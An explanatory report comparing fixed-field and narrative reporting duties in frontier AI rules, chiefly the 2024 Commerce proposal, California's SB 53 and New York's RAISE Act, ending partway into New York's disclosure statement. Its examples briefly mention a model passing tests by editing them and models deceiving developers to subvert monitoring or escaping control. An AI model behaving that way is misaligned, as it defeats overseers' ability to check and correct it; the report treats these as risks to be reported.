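# Fixed fields and free text in frontier AI reporting rules

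## What is the difference between fixed-field and narrative reporting?

Several governments require, or have proposed requiring, companies that build the most capable AI models to report on that work. Companies send some reports to officials in confidence and publish others on their websites. The reports cover how a company trained a model, what dangerous abilities its tests found, what safeguards are in place and what has gone wrong since. Each rule either specifies the form of the answers or leaves it open.

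Fixed-field reporting asks a developer to enter specific facts in a form, while narrative reporting asks for a written description. For example, a form can have a box labelled "total training compute", the amount of computation that went into training a model. This is usually measured by counting arithmetic operations, and for the largest models it comes to around 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. An imaginary developer might enter 1.6 × 10^26. If a rule instead required a description of how the developer trained the model, the same company might write that training took three months on a large cluster, that engineers restarted it twice after hardware faults, and that late in training, on programming tasks, the model began to pass some tests by editing the tests.

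The compute field gives a reader one quantity that can go straight into a spreadsheet. The narrative paragraph omits that quantity but includes a warning that wouldn't fit in the field.

### Kinds of reporting item

Most reporting requirements fall between that box and that paragraph. Four terms describe the range, from most to least restrictive.

- A fixed field takes an answer in a set form, such as a number, a date, a name or a yes/no. New York's RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, requires a model's release date.
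- A coded choice is a fixed field with a closed list of answers. A form might offer "text", "image", "audio" and "video" for what a model can produce, and nothing else.
- A prescribed heading is a topic the developer must cover, with the content and form left to the developer. The RAISE Act has one on the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). One company could fill ten pages under it and another a paragraph.
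- Open narrative is free text whose topics and structure the developer chooses. Developers often publish a long "system card" with a new model, and whatever they put in it beyond the legal minimum is open narrative.

Any of these, even a strict form, can include a catch-all question for anything relevant that the other items missed. The US Commerce Department's proposal in the Federal Register (2024) had one for "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of models, and for risks of concern to national security.

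Fixed fields are less simple than they look because each needs a definition. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which could be counted as one operation or two. A note in the Commerce proposal specifies two. Without it, two developers could honestly report the same training run as 1.6 × 10^26 and 0.8 × 10^26 operations. The proposal's reporting threshold was 10^26, so the counting method alone could have determined whether a company had to report anything.

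A similar question is which computation to include. Developers usually train a model in stages, with a long initial run and then further training to sharpen particular skills. New York's definition adds the stages together. If a company used 0.8 × 10^26 operations on the initial run and 0.3 × 10^26 afterwards, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. If a form had no instruction to add the stages, the company could enter 0.8 × 10^26 in good faith.

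Some prescribed headings that take narrative answers could easily have been fixed fields. New York, for example, requires large developers to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing a new model. A developer could answer with the evaluators' names and the number of days each had access, or with only a general sentence about valuing outside experts.

Real rules mix these types, often within a single page. A safety incident report under New York's RAISE Act has four parts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The date and the internal-use question are fixed fields, while the other two parts are prescribed headings. Calling the Act either a narrative law or a form-filling law would therefore be misleading, and jurisdictions are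 better compared item by item than law by law.

### Three tests

What should a reader want from an item? Three things, mainly, and no format is obviously best at all of them.

Fixed-field and narrative reports differ in how easily a reader can compare them. New York's legislature had comparison in mind when it found that developers' voluntary disclosures were not all "consistent and sufficient" and called for "standardized" ones. Two compute figures can be compared if both companies counted in the same way. Two paragraphs on training may be partly comparable, but omissions in them are ambiguous. If one company mentions restarting its training run and a rival doesn't, the rival may have had no faults or may have left them out. A blank fixed field at least shows the reader that an answer is missing.

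Verification is the test of whether a reader can find out that a report is true and complete. Truth and completeness come apart here. A compute figure is fairly easy to check for truth, given access to the company's records. Suppose the company had 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and ran them at 40% of that speed for 90 days:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

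An inspector could use purchase orders and electricity bills to check whether the number in a fixed field is roughly right. A narrative statement such as "we tested the model carefully for biological risks" is much harder to check unless it comes with the tests and scores. In either format, completeness is harder to check than accuracy. For example, every figure on a form can be accurate even if the form has no field for an experiment that went badly.

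Much also depends on whether the reader can ask follow-up questions. Under the Commerce proposal, officials could have sent questions to a company, which would have had seven days to answer. Someone reading a company's website has no right to an answer.

The remaining test, detection of novel risks, is whether the item can carry a warning that nobody asked for. In the example, the company could report the model's habit of editing its tests in the paragraph or under a catch-all question, but not in the compute box. This tests only the format, since somebody at the company still has to notice the problem and decide to write it down.

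The tests can conflict. A closed list makes answers easy to compare because it excludes any answer its drafters did not think of.

### The four instruments

Most of the examples below come from four sets of rules. One is defunct, one is in force, one is about to take effect, and one is a voluntary code attached to a binding law.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its rule in September 2024. The rule would have covered any US person or company that carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. It would also have covered anyone with a computing cluster that had a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations a second and links between machines faster than 300 gigabits a second. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds at the time. They would have notified BIS every quarter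 and then answered its questions. BIS would have kept the answers confidential under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

The proposal never became a rule. BIS wrote it to carry out Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final version. The revocation also ended the mandate to collect the reports. The proposal remains only as a design, but both state laws use the same 10^26 threshold.

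California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, making California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as those who have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A capable model can fall below that threshold. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year including affiliates, have heavier duties. They publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers publish a transparency report with each new model. Developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers also send it confidential summaries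 of the risks from using their own models internally.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature passed an earlier version in 2025, but an amending bill, S. 8828, replaced its text with one that uses California's thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which is unlikely to exclude many products offered online, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. As in California, developers must publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites. They must send incident reports and internal-use summaries to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement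 with that office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. From January 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents.

Unlike the other rules covered here, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The EU AI Act is binding, and signing the Code gives a company an accepted way to show that it meets the Act's duties. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, has to show this by other means. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to providers of general-purpose models in general. Its safety and security chapter applies to those whose models have "systemic risk",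 a status the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Signatories report mainly to the AI Office and to the businesses that build on their models, and they have to publish much less than California requires.

The Act's duties for these models began on August 2, 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them with fines on August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the "digital omnibus", to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. The proposal did not change the August 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models.

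### Could federal law displace the state laws?

A federal statute could override both state laws, but as of autumn 2026 none had. One attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The White House then turned to the courts. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directed the Justice Department to create a group whose main job, according to the law firm Baker Botts, is to challenge state AI laws. The attorney general created it in a January 9 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which criticizes a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". Such an order cannot strike down a state law by itself, so the government has to win in court. In April the department moved to join a suit by the AI company xAI against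 a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. That was the only state AI law the order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argues that Colorado violates the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are about catastrophic risk, so that argument doesn't obviously apply to them. A disclosure law could still face other challenges, such as a claim that it compels speech.

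In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Seven weeks of consultation followed, and the sponsors cut back the pre-emption, according to a release carried by Capitol Releases. The result was the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, of July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements. The incident reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce.

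Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. It would override state AI laws and let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. No text was public by mid-September. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) still considered the bill the most likely to lead to action in 2026, but the negotiators disagreed over how far it should go.

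Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions and requirements in the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical. The main addition in Illinois is a mandatory independent audit, which the other two states do not require, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

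A single national law would not by itself make reports easy to compare, because two companies can answer the same heading in ways that no reader could compare. Representative Scott Peters, who backs the FRONTIER Act, praised its "clear, uniform" standards in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, where "uniform" means one law for the whole country. If the state texts are already nearly identical, replacing them would probably change who receives the reports more than what the reports look like, unless Congress also required fixed fields.

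New York's office may designate a federal incident reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares its intent to follow that standard then satisfies New York's incident rule by meeting it, but must still send New York a copy of each report when it files with the federal authorities.

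## What did the 2024 Commerce Department proposal ask for?

BIS proposed adding a section, 702.7, to the regulations that govern its surveys of American industry. The draft specified who would have to report and when, but BIS left the questions for later. Companies therefore could not tell from the draft whether they would have to enter numbers, tick boxes or write paragraphs.

### From notification to answers

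The process would have started with an email. Four times a year, on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, a company would have told BIS about any training run or computing cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. The Federal Register text then has four steps:

1. BIS sends the company questions. The company has 30 calendar days to answer all of them.
2. If the answers are incomplete, BIS notifies the company, which has 14 days to resubmit. This repeats until nothing is missing.
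3. If BIS has further questions about an answer, the company has seven days to reply and can ask for longer.
4. When the company has no more reportable activities, it emails BIS to affirm this on each of the next seven quarterly dates. After that it can stop until it has something to report.

BIS had no deadline for sending its questions, so one round of reporting could last almost until the next began. A company that emailed BIS on April 15 and received questions on May 1 would have to answer by May 31. If BIS found a gap on June 10, the company would have until June 24 to fill it, and if BIS sent a clarifying question on July 1, the company would have to answer by July 8. Its next quarterly email would be due a week later.

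Both triggers are measurements, so a company could work out whether it had to report without first deciding whether its model was dangerous. BIS tied the duty to technical criteria and did not try to identify risky models in advance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's article *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The measurements were still open to interpretation. For example, BIS defined a training run to include both initial training and later fine-tuning but did not tell companies to add the two together.

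The proposal planned a separate survey for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, with a threshold a thousand times lower. *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the youth-led group Encode Justice, showed how the word "primarily" could make the survey cover the wrong models. If it means a simple majority, the survey would cover a model whose training data is 60% biological but not one trained on twice as much data, 40% of it biological, even though the second model has learned from a third more biological data.

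A threshold can also go out of date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, estimated in its *Request for Comments on the Proposed Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a company could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, without having to report it. BIS expected to update the thresholds. When it wrote the proposal, it thought all or virtually all models in use were below 10^26.

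### What the questions had to cover

BIS's questions had to address four topics. Each could have produced either kind of item, as the invented examples in this table show.

| Required topic | Possible fixed field | Possible narrative question |
|---|---|---|
| Training activities, current and planned, and their protection | Planned start date | How would you notice tampering with a training run? |
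| Ownership and possession of model weights, and their protection | Names of the owners | How do you decide who gets access? |
| Red-team results and the measures taken in response | Score on a named test | How did testers get the model to help them? |
| Other information on safety, reliability or national security | Has the model caused an accident? (yes/no) | What else should we know? |

The proposal listed four topics for BIS to ask about, and BIS could go beyond them. New York's headings, by contrast, are topics for a company to write about. Companies would have learned the "form and manner" of their answers only from instructions that BIS sent after receiving their notification.

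All four topics on the list are about models and none covers computing clusters, even though President Biden's executive order required owners of large clusters to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Those details are among the items best suited to fixed fields. BIS could have asked about clusters anyway, but MIRI recommended adding them as a fifth topic to make this explicit.

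The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had the power to require a format. Under its regulations, *15 CFR Part 702*, BIS surveys have "no set template", but an answer is noncompliant if it ignores a question's criteria or gives only totals where BIS asked for specifics. BIS can then issue a subpoena, and wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. Some surveys have had rigid formats. For its Critical Facility Survey, BIS accepted answers only in its own Excel file.

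### The January 2024 survey

BIS had already sent a mandatory survey, on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing serious security risks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at a Stanford event, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), officials emphasized "AI safety test results" above other information.

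Those results may not have been easy to compare. Boak (2024) reported that week, in *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests*, that companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard for them. Two companies could have answered the same question with scores from different tests.

The best clues to the questions come from *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), in which the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association, sought changes to them. SIIA mentioned a set of benchmarks for general performance and questions about model evaluations. It also asked BIS to focus less on "the concept of a 'pause'" in development or deployment, and objected that external evaluators are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for release. Judging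 from these objections, BIS had probably asked about both topics, perhaps in yes/no form, since SIIA wanted room for "more open-ended, explanatory responses".

The 2024 proposal would have made the earlier survey permanent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the survey a pilot in its press release announcing the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Companies that had completed the survey would have reported only additions and changes.

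### How often, and how much work?

Trade groups objected most to the quarterly schedule. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, CCIA asked for reports once or twice a year and for 60 days to answer BIS's questions. BIS had argued that quarterly reports would keep the government's information timely and that regular dates would help companies plan. CCIA replied that BIS would struggle to review so much material so quickly.

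The objection rested partly on BIS's estimate that the work would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15 companies, the top of BIS's range, each would spend an average of 333 hours, or about two months' work for one person. This is the lowest average the estimate allows, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called it BIS's maximum in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

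CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber all thought 333 hours was too low. The Chamber explained why most concretely, saying that a report would need input from the teams that run computing infrastructure, build models, test them and forecast customer demand, as well as lawyers for each. None of the three offered its own figure, so their comments are better evidence that the work is spread across a company than of how long it takes. By contrast, the Center for AI Policy argued in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that compliance costs were minimal compared with the cost of developing large models.

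CCIA and the Chamber also asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported and was still using. BIS had partly answered this in the preamble, where it promised a "simple notification" for companies with nothing new to report, but the draft regulation covered only companies with no reportable activities.

Several nonprofits thought quarterly reports were too slow. By BIS's own numbers, a cluster at the threshold can perform 10^20 operations a second, so at full capacity it would complete a 10^26-operation training run in just under 12 days. A company could decide on a run, start it and finish it between two quarterly reports. MIRI suggested that companies notify BIS within about a week of any such unplanned run. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) proposed a one-week deadline for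 reporting unforeseen dangerous capabilities, and Palisade Research, a nonprofit, proposed five days for major capability improvements with imminent implications for national defence. Encode Justice cited press reports that one developer had given its safety team nine days to test a model before release, which BIS might have learned two and a half months later under the proposed schedule.

A rule could meet both these requests and the trade groups' wish for fewer routine reports by requiring a full report once a year and a short notice within days of a specified event, though someone would have to define the event.

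### Who could see the answers?

BIS's existing regulations allow officials to disclose survey answers only if the under secretary in charge decides that withholding them would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. Wilful disclosure in any other case is a crime. Readers outside government would therefore have had no answers to compare, whichever format BIS chose.

The industry groups SIIA, CCIA and the Chamber all asked about exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and wanted that protection spelled out. In a notice for an earlier survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told respondents that their answers were exempt, but the proposal did not explicitly repeat that assurance.

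BIS acknowledged that the material was "extremely sensitive" and asked for ideas on how to collect it. Several commenters criticized the use of email. SIIA warned that anyone who broke into an inbox could find both an encrypted attachment and the separate message with its password. *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), from the model evaluator METR, suggested end-to-end encryption, while the Center for AI Policy preferred an encrypted file-sharing platform.

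Confidentiality affects what a narrative answer can contain. A company is more likely to describe a weakness in its security to an official bound by secrecy than on its website. MIRI wanted three levels of protection, so that secrets about training methods would be closely restricted while dangerous-capability results could go to the government's AI testing institute. IAPS, a think tank, went further in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, suggesting that BIS might sort reports and pass safety-critical information to other bodies.

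### Follow-up questions or a published form?

Asking questions by correspondence suits a technology that changes quickly. OpenAI's o1, which was new when comments on the proposal came in, showed that a model could improve by using more computation while answering, not only during training. A form written a year earlier would probably have had no field for this, but BIS could have added a question to its next round. Encode Justice supported the proposal partly for this reason, arguing that a rule with changeable questions would not become obsolete within two or three generations of models. If a company gave a vague answer, BIS could also have asked follow-up questions until the answer was definite.

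The proposal makes it harder for companies to predict what they will have to report. With a published form, a company can log the required figures during training. It can't do that for questions it hasn't seen, and 30 days is a short time to reconstruct the figures afterward. The Chamber complained that the proposal wasn't specific enough for companies' needs, and the Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, also wanted the final version to make clear what information BIS required.

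The draft did not require BIS to send every company the same questions or to keep the wording stable from quarter to quarter, so comparing answers would have depended on BIS choosing to do so. If BIS asked one developer for its "most serious" red-team result and another for its average result, the two answers would be little help in judging which model was safer.

Outsiders also had no draft questionnaire to criticise. The notice referred readers to its request for comments for the "potential information collection elements" BIS was considering, but that section covers the schedule, data storage and the thresholds, and lists no questions. CCIA wanted BIS to develop a standard questionnaire through open consultation and to consult again before changing it. IAPS likewise proposed that several kinds of stakeholder develop reporting standards.

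### Numbers or explanations?

Comments on the form of the answers did not split neatly between industry and safety groups. SIIA wanted explanations where safety practice was still changing. For example, some safeguards are in the application built around a model, so a question about the model alone would miss them. For computation, however, SIIA wanted a consistent counting method based on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

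METR came closest to designing a form. It suggested scores on named tests, such as the share of 40 professional-level hacking challenges a model could solve, and a checklist of security measures adopted or not adopted. It did not think numbers were enough on their own, so for studies of whether a model helps people plan biological attacks, it also wanted the participants' experience, the time they had, and whether the model had been trained not to refuse harmful requests.

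METR also saw a problem with BIS's request for information about measures "to improve performance on these red-team tests". If a test measures how well a model helps with a biological weapon, a better score means a more dangerous model. METR proposed replacing "performance" with "safety". It also wanted the regulation to name the hazards that BIS had listed only in the preamble, including biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication.

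MIRI, by contrast, suggested a long list of questions that mostly call for free-text answers. Most begin with "describe", "outline" or "provide details", and they cover subjects from novel training techniques to who has authority to shut a cluster down. The few numerical items are mainly about hardware: the number of chips, total power use and the share of a cluster's time spent on training. Palisade Research proposed accompanying the red-team reports with a short summary form that non-experts could understand.

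The Future of Life Institute asked BIS to make red-team exercises comparable by defining categories of information to report, including the method, the scenarios tested, the errors found and any data left out. It also wanted anonymised profiles of the testers, with their discipline, years of experience and type of employer. But it warned against relying on averages. In its example, 100 biologists test whether a model helps with building a weapon, and the average improvement over other methods is 10%. Ten improve by 20% and another ten don't improve at all. A field for the average would be accurate but would hide the ten people the model helped most, so the institute asked for the raw data or, failing that, the range and distribution of the results.

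## What do the California and New York laws make developers disclose?

BIS planned to send its questions only after a company had notified it. California and New York list the required items in their statutes, so a developer can read them before it starts training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the RAISE Act text from the New York State Senate both require four documents: a safety framework, a transparency report, a summary of the risks from internal use, and a report on any incident. New York also requires a disclosure statement about the company.

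| Document | Who produces it | Who reads it | Fixed fields | Prescribed headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | The public | 0 | 10 |
| Transparency report: basic items | All frontier developers | The public | 5 | 2 |
| Transparency report: risk summaries | Large developers | The public | 0 | 4 |
| Internal-use risk summary | Large developers | State office | 0 | 1 |
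| Incident report | All frontier developers | State office | 2 | 2 |
| Disclosure statement (New York only) | Large developers | State office | 4 | 0 |

The statutes don't label their items by type, so these counts involve some judgement. "Languages supported" is in the fixed column because the answer is a list of names, while "intended uses" needs at least a sentence. Neither law includes a coded choice. The kinds of output a model supports would count as one if either law listed options to pick from.

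Unlike the Commerce proposal, the two laws have no catch-all question. The closest equivalent is a summary of "other steps" due at release, which covers only steps the developer took to fulfil its own framework.

### The framework

A large developer's framework has to cover ten topics:

1. how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice
2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
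3. the safeguards it applies in light of those assessments
4. how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
5. its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. when it updates the framework, and how it decides that a modified model needs a new report
7. the cybersecurity of unreleased model weights
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
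9. the internal governance that makes sure all this happens
10. the risks from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

The frameworks that California and New York require cover the same topics, but the two laws word the requirement differently. In California a framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" each topic, and in New York it "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two frameworks identical, which is true of the topics but not the wording. A company that wrote one paragraph per topic would have an easier time defending its framework in California, although neither law specifies how much detail is enough.

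Most of the headings depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which both laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. A developer can write about other dangers, such as a chatbot that encourages delusions, but the ten headings don't require it.

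The framework, which the developer writes itself, also determines much of what it has to report later. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise the risk assessments it carried out "pursuant to" that framework. Suppose one company commits to running a 200-question virology test on every model and treats a score above 60% as dangerous. Another commits to having a panel of its own biologists judge whether the model gives "meaningful" help. The first company will later publish a summary of its test results and the second a summary of its panel's opinion, and both will have complied.

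A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million in California. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties give developers some reason to make modest or vague commitments, since precise ones are easier to break.

The sixth heading affects how often reports appear. A developer must publish a new transparency report with each new model and each "substantially modified" version of an old one, and its framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. One company might issue a report for every update that improves test scores, while another might wait until a model crosses a danger threshold. Differences in the number of reports they publish would then reflect their definitions more than how often their models changed.

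Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Neither law requires them to keep the old version online, so an outsider may need a previously saved copy to check the justification against the change.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer has to publish seven basic items when it deploys a model:

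- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it supports
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

The first five are fixed fields, and they contain almost no information about safety. Two companies could release models on the same day that support the same languages and produce the same types of output. The fixed fields in their reports would differ only in the companies' websites and contact details, even if one model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent and the other couldn't.

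The other two basic items could reveal a little more. For instance, a company would list a ban on using the model in weapons research under restrictions, though it might impose the same ban whether the model was dangerous or harmless.

The risk information is in four summaries that only large developers have to add. These cover the assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the "other steps" under the framework. The laws prescribe all four headings, but a developer could report "results" as a score, a range or just a sentence concluding that the model stayed below the company's threshold.

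The most surprising omission is training compute. Both laws apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, yet no document under either law has a field for the figure. If a company releases a powerful model without a transparency report, an outsider can't easily tell whether the model fell just below the threshold or the company broke the law. California's legislature seems to have anticipated some of this difficulty. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, considering, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

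The split between large developers and other developers also leaves a gap. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and publish only the seven basic items. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a company that grew from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not have to publish a framework or any risk summaries until 2028. Only large developers face civil penalties for missing documents and unreported incidents.

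An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill passed. At that threshold, the start-up in the example would have had to publish its risk assessments too.

### When a system card will do

Neither state has a template for the transparency report. Both laws let a developer comply by publishing the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card." The developer must still include every required item, but the items don't need to be together, in a particular order or under the names the statute uses.

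One developer could therefore publish a single page with eleven labelled entries. Another could put the release date on the first page of a 200-page system card, the supported languages in an appendix and the work of outside evaluators in five different chapters. Both would comply with the law if they published the information clearly and conspicuously.

This removes one of the main advantages of a form. On the single page, a reader would quickly notice a missing entry for third-party evaluators. In the system card, they would have to read all 200 pages to be sure the company had left it out, and might still wonder whether a passing reference to "external partners" was meant to be the answer. Software that collected release dates or languages from every report would also have to handle a different layout for each company, and perhaps for each model.

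There are still good reasons for the clause. Several developers were publishing system cards before any law required them, and a separate state report would have made them write the same thing twice. It might also have led some to publish only the shorter state report and drop the system card. A system card usually has room to describe the tests, which makes a summary of their results easier to interpret.

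The clause also makes it hard to tell how much disclosure the law requires. A company may include thirty pages on a model's odd behaviour in training voluntarily, or because its lawyers think the pages belong under "results". If the next card omits them, a reader won't know whether the company has dropped a voluntary disclosure or a required one. Companies may also redact some material. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

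### Risks from internal use

Under both laws, a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. A model that only the company's own staff use therefore needs no transparency report, however capable it is. Instead, large developers send the state "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" resulting from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

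The laws specify nothing about the summary beyond that phrase. They set no subheadings or minimum length, and they include no field for the model's name or what the company uses it for. One developer could reasonably send one page and another could send a hundred.

Both laws call for a summary of "any" assessment, but neither says whether a developer that made no assessment during a quarter must report that. A state official who received nothing in April would not know whether the company had skipped its assessment or forgotten to send the summary. BIS's confirmation emails would have avoided a similar problem, and a yes/no field for "did you carry out an assessment this quarter?" would avoid this one.

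California and New York have different rules for changing the reporting schedule. Under California's law, a developer can set another "reasonable" schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while under New York's it must request one and the state's office has to agree. A company that prefers to report every six months can notify California of the change, but it must keep sending quarterly summaries to New York until the office there accepts it.

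New York's office may pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies. California's law allows similar sharing of incident reports and whistleblower reports, but does not list the internal-use summaries. Neither state's public records law gives outsiders access to the summaries.

An earlier draft of the California law might have made this material public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed removing internal-use assessments from public disclosure among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. The summaries may be franker because they are confidential, as BIS hoped the answers it received would be, but without a prescribed structure their contents are hard to predict.

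### Incident reports

California's incident report has the same four items as New York's: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. An event is a critical safety incident in four cases:

- Someone gains access to model weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
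- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Three of the four categories require actual harm. California's lawmakers narrowed some of them this way while considering the bill. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law had not applied to a hack involving OpenAI.

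The item on why an event qualifies could easily have been a coded choice among these four cases. Officials could then count the incidents of each kind without interpreting written explanations. They will have to count them somehow, because both states require yearly reports with "anonymized and aggregated" information on incidents. California's first report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. If there are only a handful of incidents, officials could easily read the explanations, and a written explanation can also cover an event that fits two categories or only doubtfully fits one.

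The states differ most in their deadlines. In California, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, the deadline is 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has.

Suppose a model escapes its developer's control on March 1 and someone is injured. On March 8 an engineer finds logs that point to the model, and on March 10 the company confirms it. New York's report is probably due on March 11, because the logs were enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. California's is due on March 25 if "discovering" means confirming, or on March 23 if it means finding the logs. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

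The four items each state requires would not show whether the company in this example had met its deadline. The report must include the date of the incident, March 1, but both deadlines depend on what the company knew and when. An official who received the report on March 20 could not tell whether it was on time or nine days late under New York's law. A second field for the date of discovery would fix most of this problem.

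The list also omits the name of the model, the number of people hurt and whether the model is still running. A sensible company would include these in its "short and plain statement", but a company that left them out could argue that it had supplied everything on the list. Three days is often too short to find out why an incident happened. Developers may file an amended report when they learn more, but the reporting provisions don't require them to.

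Members of the public can also report incidents, using the same four items. An outsider who has watched a model behave alarmingly might easily give the date and description, but would have little idea whether the model had been in internal use or whether its behaviour demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. The offices must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

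California's law also encourages developers to report incidents that involve models below the frontier threshold. New York did not copy that sentence.

### New York's disclosure statement

New York's additional document consists almost entirely of fixed fields. A large developer has to state:

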